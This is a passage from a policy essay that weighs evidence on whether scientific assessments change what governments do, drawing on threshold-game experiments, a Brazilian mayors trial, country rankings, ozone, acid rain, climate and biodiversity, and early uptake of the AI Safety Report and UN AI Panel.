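Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and could buy up to ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. But if the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips. The players could see one another's proposals and pledges, but none were binding.

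Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was between 100 and 200. For them, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips. The researchers also told half the groups in each category that the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold reached it. In each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All 20 groups that did not know the threshold met disaster. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four had at best a 20% chance of avoiding it, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no significant effect.

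Members of the groups that did not know the threshold proposed an average of about 167 chips, compared with about 150 in the other groups, but bought only about half of what they had proposed. Nearly 80% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of the players who knew the threshold kept or exceeded their pledges. Governments that announce strong goals for AI safety may therefore be sincere about the danger and still do much less than they promised.

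A second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), compared five ranges with the same average threshold. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after a 5-cent return, and disaster cost €15, so the theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95). For each range, 100 students played in ten groups.

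| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The change came where the theory had predicted it, although players with the wider ranges still bought some chips, mostly cheap ones, when the theory predicted that they would buy none. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012 exactly, which suggests that the two papers share those sessions. If so, the new evidence comes from 30 groups.

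Players in both experiments decided once, with all the information they would ever get, whereas governments decide repeatedly and receive an assessment after they have begun. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment closer to these conditions, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six for ten rounds, and each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. Players whose group missed the threshold lost 90% of the money they had left.

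Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range, either $84–156 or $108–132.

| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

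The wider warning had no significant effect on what groups contributed. The narrower one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the rise from 42% to 61% in the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant with only ten groups per condition. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although another $2 per player would have been enough for a typical group. People may therefore accept a risk of disaster even when they get good information in time.

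Uncertainty also did less damage here than in the single-decision games, where groups with a wide range had almost no chance of success. Hurlstone and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since the experiments differed in several ways. But governments also watch one another over many years, so the earlier results may understate their chances.

The parallel with AI is loose because every player knew the range and the odds, and nobody can give governments a comparable range for AI. The UN Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, for example, gave no numerical estimate of the risk of losing control. An honest assessment of advanced AI would therefore probably leave the range much too wide for fear alone to sustain restraint.

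The players were also equal, whereas only a few states have companies at the frontier of AI. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a large emitter such as China or the United States has reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will, because its cuts may then prevent catastrophe. The same could apply to AI. Two governments may find it easier than ten to reach an understanding, and each would know that its own conduct mattered.

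But a state that keeps developing AI while its rival holds back avoids the sacrifice of restraint and may also gain a lead, an advantage the game leaves out. In the ten-state game, restraint only just holds when the range is 3 units wide, so any such gain would make defection the better choice. The players in Magdeburg could also trust the computer to count everyone's chips, while a government may be unable to tell whether a rival has stopped training a model. Inspectors could find that out, which an assessment of published research cannot do.

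Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where a threshold is very uncertain, countries need to impose penalties, such as trade restrictions. For AI, this would mean giving some authority to an agreement or an institution. But many uses of AI need no such arrangement. A hospital that checks its AI tools protects its patients whatever other countries do, and a government that only needs to know which checks work could find out from an assessment.

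### A trial with Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that research can change what political leaders do comes from towns in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities.

One experiment asked 764 local officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up some of their lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved roughly a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's, and further if the study was large. About a quarter did not change their minds. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

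The other experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what such letters contain and how much they had raised payments in earlier trials. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents reported using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors stayed away, an invitation raised the figure by only about 4 points.

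The effect probably came through learning, since the mayors who attended, and even their tax officials, later had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked. But the session may also have worked by bringing the letters to the mayors' attention, and Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well.

The trial's conditions were close to ideal. The subject was salient because mayors want more revenue, and an organisation they trusted had arranged the session, which helped with credibility and legitimacy. The letters were cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, and they worked whether or not the next town sent any. Some AI policies are similar, such as asking a supplier how it protects coding agents from hidden instructions. For such policies, the trial gives good reason to expect an assessment to change what some governments do, especially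 if someone explains it to them in person, as members of the AI Safety Report's advisory panel could.

The trial gives much less reason for optimism about a government that would have to restrain its leading AI companies. The Brazilian mayors had no reason to resist what they learned, whereas restraining those companies would be expensive and contentious, and might help a rival.

### When an assessment ranks countries

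Rankings are a more forceful way of using information. Every year since 2001, the United States has published a report on human trafficking that ranks countries by what their governments do about it, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). Since 2004 it has also had a "watch list" just above Tier 3. When the report began, less than 10% of states had made trafficking a crime. A little over a decade later, about 70% had.

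Kelley and Simmons found that countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in a given year between 2000 and 2011 as countries it did not yet cover. The table shows how the likelihood varied with the grade, after allowing for factors such as civil liberties and how many neighbouring countries already had a law.

| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with countries not in the report |
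|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The estimated effects of a Tier 2 rating are barely distinguishable from zero. By the third year after a country first fell to the watch list or below, its likelihood of passing a law had doubled. Governments plainly noticed their grades. In 2008, for example, Pakistan's Interior Ministry announced that an upgrade had improved the country's international stature, and credited its minister.

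These grades were not random, so other causes may explain part of the difference. The most obvious is that American officials singled out countries that were about to act anyway, but Kelley and Simmons found little sign of this. Countries with poor civil liberties were more likely to receive a bad grade and less likely to pass a law. American aid had little effect by itself, although a bad grade could in principle cost a country some of it. However, the study measured whether countries passed laws, not whether they enforced them. The United States is also an unusually powerful examiner, so a UN panel could not count on the same attention.

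The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how cheaply and quickly a company could operate under their rules. The Bank had many other ways to put pressure on governments, but added a ranking because it was easy to understand. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) shows that leaders took it seriously. In 2012 President Putin set out to raise Russia from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia's president wanted to move the country from 109th to 40th. Rwanda wrote one of the report's indicators into its national strategy for reducing poverty, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

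More than 50 states set up committees that used the report to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these states made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in states without a committee. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. This comparison cannot show that the ranking caused the reforms, since governments that already wanted to deregulate had more reason to set up a committee. But Doshi and colleagues found that states with committees gained about twice as many places for each reform, which suggests they were choosing reforms for their effect on the ranking.

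Such choices show the power of rankings, but also a weakness. The Doing Business scores recorded what the law required, and one study found them largely unrelated to how long firms waited for permits. James Bisbee and three co-authors (2019) found a similar problem with the UN's Millennium Development Goals, which set a target for primary education but not for secondary. Governments shifted effort towards primary enrolment at the expense of secondary schools, most of all where they were least accountable to their citizens. If someone ranked countries by how many of their AI developers had published safety plans, governments might well get developers to publish more plans without making any model safer.

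### Why rankings cost more sovereignty

A ranking affects a state's standing far more than an ordinary assessment does, because it shows which government has done worst and gives newspapers a result to repeat. A review of research on human trafficking or AI can describe the problem without identifying the worst government.

A ranking also puts pressure on a state's freedom to decide. Whoever designs it has to define good policy, and the World Bank counted almost anything that made business cheaper or faster as an improvement. Trade unions objected that this ignored workers, and environmentalists said it discouraged proper checks on building projects. A government that disagreed with the Bank could keep its rules, but it would rank lower.

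Other institutions can attach consequences to a report's results, as a trade agreement did with the Codex food standards. Since 2004 American law has linked foreign aid to countries' grades on human trafficking, though the United States has rarely withheld any aid. An American aid agency also uses some of the Doing Business indicators to choose which countries to support.

States with low grades have good reason to oppose the grading. China led an effort to remove the rankings from the World Bank's Doing Business report, which the Bank ended in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data, including China's. In Berlin, the IPCC's delegates deleted charts that did not even rank individual countries.

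Neither the AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel ranks governments. This makes them easier to accept, but it also makes the effects of the trafficking report and Doing Business a poor guide to the influence of the Report and the Panel. Each government could see in those earlier publications where it stood and what it could do to move up by the following year. A minister who reads that safeguards are weak in general can assume that the problem lies in another country.

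The AI assessments could partly follow the example of the country rankings by comparing companies instead of countries. Officials, customers and investors could use the comparison much as they used the rankings, and most governments would have no grade to defend. But the burden would still fall mainly on the United States and China, and companies that feared a bad grade might be less willing to volunteer evidence.

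## What governments did after assessments of ozone, acid rain, climate and biodiversity

The Brazilian trial could measure the effect of information because the mayors who received it were chosen at random. Nobody can run such a trial on treaties about the ozone layer or the climate. Governments tend to commission an assessment when concern about a problem is already rising, and the same concern may lead them to act. An assessment may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the treaty that followed it.

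### Separating influence from coincidence

Uptake means traceable use of an assessment in a law, policy, court ruling or negotiation. It is fairly easy to find because people tend to quote what they use, but it does not prove that the assessment changed the outcome. A minister who has already decided to ban a chemical may quote a scientific report only to defend the decision.

Some evidence comes closer to proving whether an assessment influenced a decision. Timing is useful when it is precise, as when a company reverses its position within days of a report and no other event in between explains the change. Private records, such as Ambassador Lodge's telegrams about the radiation committee, can show what officials thought of a report when they were not defending a policy in public. A treaty may contain figures that its drafters could only have taken from an assessment. If two countries receive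 the same report but only one acts, the report cannot be the whole explanation.

The book that Clark and colleagues introduced relies heavily on such comparisons. In one chapter, Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because politics there had changed, and less because the assessments had. In another, Wendy Torrance examined the conclusions and political context of the 1985 Villach conference to explain why it transformed the debate on climate change when earlier assessments had not.

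Clark and colleagues also came to think that their original test, whether governments adopted policies they would not have adopted otherwise, missed too much, so they also began looking for changes in who took part in a debate, what those people believed and how they described the problem. This wider test can detect slow and indirect effects, but it also makes it easier to claim that an assessment had influence. The original, stricter test is the relevant one for judging whether an assessment changes what governments do.

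### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not agree on international limits until 1987.

González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, write that policymakers faced an existential risk from ozone depletion, listened to science and acted. The order of events partly supports this explanation.

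| Year | Assessment | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | – | Vienna Convention: cooperation, with no limits on CFCs |
| 1986 | First major international assessment | – |
| 1987 | – | Montreal Protocol: cut CFCs by half |
| 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel | – |
| 1989 | First reports of the Protocol's own panels | – |
| 1990 | – | London: developed countries to end CFC use by 2000 |

The 1986 assessment gave negotiators a common analysis of the threat a year before the Montreal Protocol, but it came too late for the Vienna Convention. The American agency NOAA lists both the assessment and the convention under 1985, the year in the assessment's title, although the three volumes appeared in 1986. A reader of that list could easily think the assessment led to the convention.

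Negotiators in Montreal also acted before scientists had answered the most alarming questions. In 1985 researchers had reported an extreme seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica and, separately, large losses worldwide. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson 2003) recounts that scientists did not resolve either claim until the year after the Protocol. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty imposed real short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative. Nobody could yet prove the harm, so if science persuaded governments to sign, it did so by making the risk look serious enough to insure against.

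The best evidence that an assessment changed a decision concerns a company, DuPont, which was the largest producer of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three American senators that the science did not justify stopping production. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It had other reasons to consider this, since it was developing alternatives and the Protocol already required cuts, but neither had changed in those three weeks. However, the panel had reanalysed satellite and ground measurements, which goes well beyond what either AI assessment does.

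Peter Haas, who developed the idea of an epistemic community, gives experts much of the credit for the regulation of CFCs in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). After more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP is based, he concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected when governments acted and how strictly. Its members briefed governments and manufacturers, and some gained control of the channels through which officials made decisions. He thought they mattered mainly because they influenced the American government and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and firm.

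Pressure also came from outside the network. Senators had introduced bills in 1987 to restrict CFCs, and Benedick agreed at a hearing that these had helped him negotiate a strong treaty. American companies that expected limits at home had reason to want the same limits for their European competitors. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that historians who concentrate on states underrate the role of companies, which mattered because ozone depletion could be solved mainly through technology.

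Edward Parson makes a related argument about the assessments themselves in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Negotiations were deadlocked for ten years before the Montreal Protocol, and several attempts to assess ways of replacing CFCs failed during that time. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, whatever the cost. A National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50%. Both studies drew on industry's views, and supporters of regulation lacked the technical knowledge to rebut them.

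Reviews of atmospheric science did not end the deadlock either. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss from CFCs fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984, which made waiting look sensible.

Governments agreed to set up expert panels under the Protocol in 1988, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview*. Parson thinks the technology panel made the greatest difference. Its organisers divided the work by use, such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, and recruited engineers mainly from the companies that bought CFCs. They excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted the producers after years of obstruction. The engineers tested each other's claims about particular substitutes and repeatedly found that cuts could go further and faster than people had thought. Most of these judgements proved accurate or slightly cautious. Within 15 years, use of ozone-depleting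 chemicals had fallen by 95%.

The engineers took part because the Protocol had just ordered a 50% cut that their companies could not meet alone, and the panel let them share knowledge without breaking competition law. They then persuaded others in their industries to switch, so the panel lowered the cost of the cuts as well as estimating it. The panel had no authority over any company or state, but it might have attracted few good engineers without a treaty that had such authority.

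Haas and Parson mostly explain different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. Haas is more convincing on how the United States and DuPont came to support limits, and Parson is more convincing on why governments could tighten those limits so quickly after 1987. Neither account shows that a review of published research would have been enough by itself.

### Acid rain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid on forests and lakes. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. Members of a 1985 protocol promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain and Poland, two of the largest sources, refused to join the protocol.

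A flat cut was simple to negotiate but did not account for where the acid fell or what each country would have to pay. It may also have achieved little. The political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that members had reduced their emissions considerably, but that the protocol had no discernible effect on emissions. The countries most willing to sign had been those that were going to make the cuts anyway.

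For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model that scientists from East and West had built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The model estimated each country's emissions and calculated where the wind would carry them. It then compared the acid that landed in each square of a map of Europe with the square's "critical load", the most acid that an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage.

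Meeting the critical load everywhere was impossible with the technology of the time, so negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the acid falling on each square and its critical load. A square that received 30 units and could tolerate 10 would get a target of 18.

RAINS then searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet the targets.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
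| Share of its sulphur that lands on the forest | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Cut needed to spare the forest one tonne | 4 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Cost of each tonne cut | $100 | $60 |
| Cost of sparing the forest one tonne | $400 | $600 |

Country B can cut a tonne of sulphur more cheaply, but Country A should cut first because more of its sulphur reaches the forest. The real model solved this problem for all of Europe at once and included the rising cost to each country of further cuts.

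Governments signed the resulting protocol in Oslo in June 1994. It gave each country its own target. Germany had to cut its sulphur emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Poland by 37%. Politics also affected the targets. Britain agreed to cut 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010, which was slower than the model's solution implied. Still, the negotiators could hardly have arrived at such varied targets without a shared model, so the protocol is unusually strong evidence that an assessment shaped a treaty's text.

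The effect of RAINS on air pollution is harder to establish. European sulphur emissions fell by about three-quarters between 1980 and 2004, but partly for other reasons. British power companies switched from coal to gas after privatisation, heavy industry collapsed in the former communist countries, and European Community law limited emissions from large power stations. RAINS gave governments a fair and efficient way to divide up cuts, but some of those cuts would have happened anyway.

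American experience with acid rain suggests that an assessment can be well funded and thorough but still have little influence on legislation. In 1980 Congress launched a ten-year national assessment, which cost more than $500 million. Legislators made little use of its earlier findings, and Congress passed a strong law on sulphur in 1990 before the final synthesis appeared. The scientists had studied lakes, forests and the atmosphere in great detail but had not organised the work around the choices that legislators faced.

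### Climate treaties and emissions

*Climate change hazard* compares how science led to policy on acid rain, ozone and climate. It reports that governments built efficient legal systems to deal with the first two, while the gap between science and policy on climate has widened. Yet scientists had suspected that people could warm the climate long before they understood the other two problems.

Governments did use the IPCC's findings, so a lack of uptake does not explain the difference. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. The International Court of Justice has found that the convention reflected the report's findings "to a large extent". One of those findings was that industrialised countries, which produced most of the emissions, should take the lead in cutting them. In Cancún in 2010, governments cited the IPCC's fourth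 assessment when they agreed that warming should stay below 2°C. The European Union had already adopted that limit in 1996. The IPCC had not recommended it, and could not have done so under its rules.

The IPCC's influence is clearer in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Its fifth assessment had found that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people ever emit, so temperatures will keep rising until net emissions reach zero. In Paris, governments agreed to balance emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century, an aim that earlier climate treaties did not contain.

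*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes all six IPCC assessments as closely tied to international policy and credits the panel with broad changes in practice. Governments also influenced what the IPCC studied. After small island states campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C, the Paris conference adopted it as a goal and asked the IPCC to study it. The IPCC published its report in 2018.

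That report found that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. A week after it came out, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to change the country's target, which was an 80% cut by 2050. The advisers recommended net zero in May 2019. They found that it would cost no more than Parliament in 2008 had expected the 80% cut to cost, because technologies such as wind power and batteries had become much cheaper. Parliament made the new target law in June. The IPCC's report prompted the review and supplied the date, but falling costs made the stricter target easier to adopt.

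The European Union, Japan and South Korea then pledged to reach net zero by 2050, China by 2060 and India by 2070. The different dates suggest that governments adapted the IPCC's finding to what they thought they could manage. Mass protests by young people, cheap solar power and diplomatic pressure before the 2021 Glasgow climate conference also encouraged these pledges. The United States promised net zero by 2050 under President Biden, then abandoned the goal under President Trump.

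Carbon dioxide emissions have risen since 1990 despite governments' pledges to cut them. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected 38.1 billion tonnes from fossil fuels that year, compared with about 23 billion in 1990. For 2026, CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports a projected fall of 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, which implies that the 2025 figure has been revised upwards. Part of the fall comes from the growth of solar and wind power, but the drop in oil emissions is probably a temporary response to the energy shock from the conflict with Iran. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

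These figures show that 36 years of assessments have not solved the problem, but emissions might have risen further without them. Growth in fossil emissions slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to less than 1% a year over the past decade, and the subsidies that helped make solar power cheap were partly climate policy. Nobody has shown how much of the slowdown is due to the IPCC. Its influence on the agreements governments sign is well documented, but an effect on emissions, though plausible, is much less certain.

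### How the Court used the IPCC's findings

In 2019, 27 students at the University of the South Pacific began campaigning for the International Court of Justice to rule on climate change, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*. In 2023, 132 governments co-sponsored a UN resolution that asked the Court what international law requires of states, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

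In November 2024 the judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists to understand the science, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports. They adopted their opinion unanimously and delivered it on 23 July 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

In its opinion, the International Court of Justice relied mainly on IPCC reports for the facts, because the states in the case agreed that the reports were the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, requires each state to take reasonable care ("due diligence") to prevent significant harm to the environment. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what scientists know about the risk, so a government that ignores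 the IPCC's findings may find it harder to argue that it took enough care. A commentary from the University of Auckland describes the science as thoroughly interwoven with the judges' analysis of this duty.

The findings also affected how the judges read the Paris Agreement. Its text commits governments to holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At later conferences, governments emphasized 1.5°C more, in decisions that drew on the IPCC's work. The judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the agreement's primary temperature goal, and that national climate plans must be capable of making an adequate contribution to it.

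Under the opinion, states must make adequate efforts towards the 1.5°C goal, but they would not automatically break the law if the world missed it. IISD's interpretation that the target is legally binding is therefore slightly too strong. The opinion is advisory, so no state has to obey it, but lawyers can cite it in national courts, whose judgments do bind governments.

The IPCC summaries that states approved could not prescribe policy. But the judges later used IPCC findings, including those of a synthesis report published only two years earlier, to help decide how much an existing legal duty required. The reports thus came to limit states' sovereignty after they were approved, much as the Codex food standards did through a trade agreement. This depended on the duty already existing and on states agreeing in court that the reports were reliable. Governments have approved neither AI assessment,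 and the United States voted against the UN Panel, so a lawyer would find it much harder to use either assessment in this way.

### Biodiversity

Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, the same year as the climate convention, but did not set up IPBES, the panel that assesses biodiversity, until two decades later.

The first IPBES assessment on a single topic, in February 2016, found that more than three-quarters of the world's leading food crops depend at least partly on animals for pollination. That December, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity endorsed its main messages, and the Netherlands launched a coalition of countries that pledged to protect pollinators. In 2018 the convention adopted an international plan of action on pollinators, and the European Union started its own initiative. Governments acted quickly, but England and the United States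 already had national pollinator strategies before the assessment, so the issue had political support without it.

The toughest action was the EU's ban in April 2018 on outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides, which can harm bees. The EU based the ban on evaluations by the European Food Safety Authority rather than on the IPBES assessment. The authority's reviews are part of the legal process for approving pesticides, and EU law required regulators to respond to them, whereas governments could welcome the IPBES assessment without changing anything.

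The 2019 global assessment received far more attention, mainly for its estimate that about a million species face extinction. In Montreal in December 2022, the convention's members agreed on 23 targets for 2030, in a text that cites the assessment as evidence of biodiversity's decline. The assessment strengthened the case for acting, but others largely decided what action to take. Conservation scientists and a group of countries led by Costa Rica and France had promoted the best-known target, protecting 30% of the world's land and sea, which IPBES had not recommended.

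Governments have made weaker use of biodiversity assessments in national policy. Countries fully met none of the 20 global targets they set for 2020. They promised to submit new national plans by the autumn of 2024, but only 44 of the convention's 196 members had done so by the end of that year's conference in Cali, Colombia. An outside panel that reviewed IPBES in 2019 rated its assessments more highly than its work to help governments use them.

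The book by Clark and colleagues reports that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes this partly to the low priority India gave global environmental problems. Better science would not have made the assessments more salient there.

### Four features compared, with AI

The four problems differ in ways that help to explain these results.

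| Problem | Cost of action | Key actors | Substitutes | Treaty ready to use findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Modest, and soon falling | A few chemical companies and their customers | Found for most uses within years | Yes, with regular reviews |
| Acid rain | Moderate | Power stations in a few dozen countries | Filters, cleaner coal and gas | Yes |
| Climate | High at first, now falling | Every country and most industries | Good for electricity, poor for some industries | Yes, but governments set their own targets |
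| Biodiversity | High where farming or fishing must change | Hundreds of millions of land users | Few | Yes, but weak |
| Advanced AI | Low for many safeguards, high for restraint | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Partial | No |

Four cases cannot show which feature matters most, especially as the favourable features tend to occur together. But climate and biodiversity both had treaties that could use the findings, so a treaty alone is not enough. The features also change over time. The panel on CFC substitutes helped reduce the cost of action, and cheap solar power has made climate policy easier than it was in 1990.

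The cost of acting on AI depends on the action. Testing a hospital's software or protecting a coding agent from hidden instructions costs little compared with the harm it may prevent, as was the case with ozone. Delaying or abandoning a more capable model is at least as hard as acting on climate, because it could cost the developer billions of dollars and the developer's government might fear losing a strategic lead.

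AI looks most like ozone in how few key actors it has. An agreement among a handful of companies and two governments would cover most of the world's most capable models. This helps only if those few can agree, and a single refusal matters a great deal. Winning over the United States and DuPont brought much of the world along on CFCs, so a US refusal would have done similarly large damage.

Substitutes are harder to find for AI than for the coolants that damaged the ozone layer. A refrigerator works just as well with a different coolant. The equivalent for AI would be a model that did the same work without the danger. Developers can add safeguards that make a model less useful to someone building a weapon, but the UN Panel found no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. So a company that wants an agent to work for days without supervision cannot yet buy a safe one.

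No existing treaty provides a way to turn findings about advanced AI into limits. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no caps or thresholds for the most capable models that governments could tighten after a new assessment. The Global Dialogue can only discuss the UN Panel's report, so for now an assessment of AI can influence policy mainly through national governments.

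AI also differs from all four problems. Pouget and colleagues consider its effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to geopolitical tensions and national strategy. Some governments believe that leading in AI will bring a military advantage, which no government believed about producing CFCs. Even a clear finding of danger might therefore persuade a government to try to get ahead of its rivals.

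A technical panel like the one on CFCs might still help with narrower problems, such as protecting coding agents or detecting dangerous biological requests. Parson identified three conditions for such a panel to work. The problem must be too hard for one firm to solve easily, the experts must have different interests and know enough to check each other, and companies must gain from taking part without expecting the panel to decide which of them wins. Leading AI companies could probably meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful because they compete fiercely and guard their methods. The CFC users sent their best engineers when they faced a binding 50% cut, and AI companies would have less reason to do so if they expected no comparable limit.

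## What governments have done since the AI assessments

Governments have had the AI Safety Report since May 2024, but the UN Panel's preliminary report only since July 2026. Several kinds of evidence could show that governments used these reports. A minister may mention a report in a speech, though this proves little. A law or official guidance may cite it, or officials may attribute a changed decision to it. The best evidence would be that governments that used a report acted differently from similar governments that did not.

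### Mentions in Geneva and New Delhi

According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, delegates at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 discussed the UN Panel's findings in four groups: AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. IISD described the Panel's report as evidence on which governments could base policy.

The agenda probably owed more to earlier consultations than to the Panel. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers had spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. On 23 July, experts met to discuss the summer's summits under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. Several credited the Panel's report with giving the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well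 as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. If the first group is right, the Panel has already modestly widened what the UN talks about.

Secretary-General Guterres also announced several initiatives in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a pledge on child safety, a network for capacity-building, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme to make AI's environmental effects more transparent. The Panel had written about all these subjects, but its report came out only five days before the meeting and already described the fund as the Secretary-General's proposal. The idea for the fund therefore did not come from the report, though the report could help him justify it.

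The AI Safety Report had a similar reception in New Delhi in February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session at which Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, discussed the new edition with Bengio. She compared AI to aviation, saying that Singapore builds no aircraft but its airport depends on others to build and maintain them safely. She then described a Singaporean law that requires online platforms to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. Parliament passed that law in 2025, before the new edition came out, and she did not credit the report for it.

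Singapore made more definite use of the previous edition, the first full AI Safety Report. In 2025 its government hosted a conference of AI scientists, who then published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that explicitly builds on the report. The Consensus guides researchers and their funders but requires nothing of AI companies.

At the New Delhi session, Bengio suggested that findings are slow to become law because the AI Safety Report presents only evidence, leaving ministers who want to act to work out the possible policies alone. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, saw the same gap. Bengio proposed that scientists also set out policy options and their likely consequences, without choosing between them. The IPCC's volume on mitigation already does something like this for climate policy, so the change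 would not break the rule against prescribing policy.

### California, Brussels and Beijing

The best evidence that the AI Safety Report influenced a law comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, drew on the AI Safety Report published that January. In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, and said it built on the academics' recommendations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July discussion traces the reporting rules to both reports.

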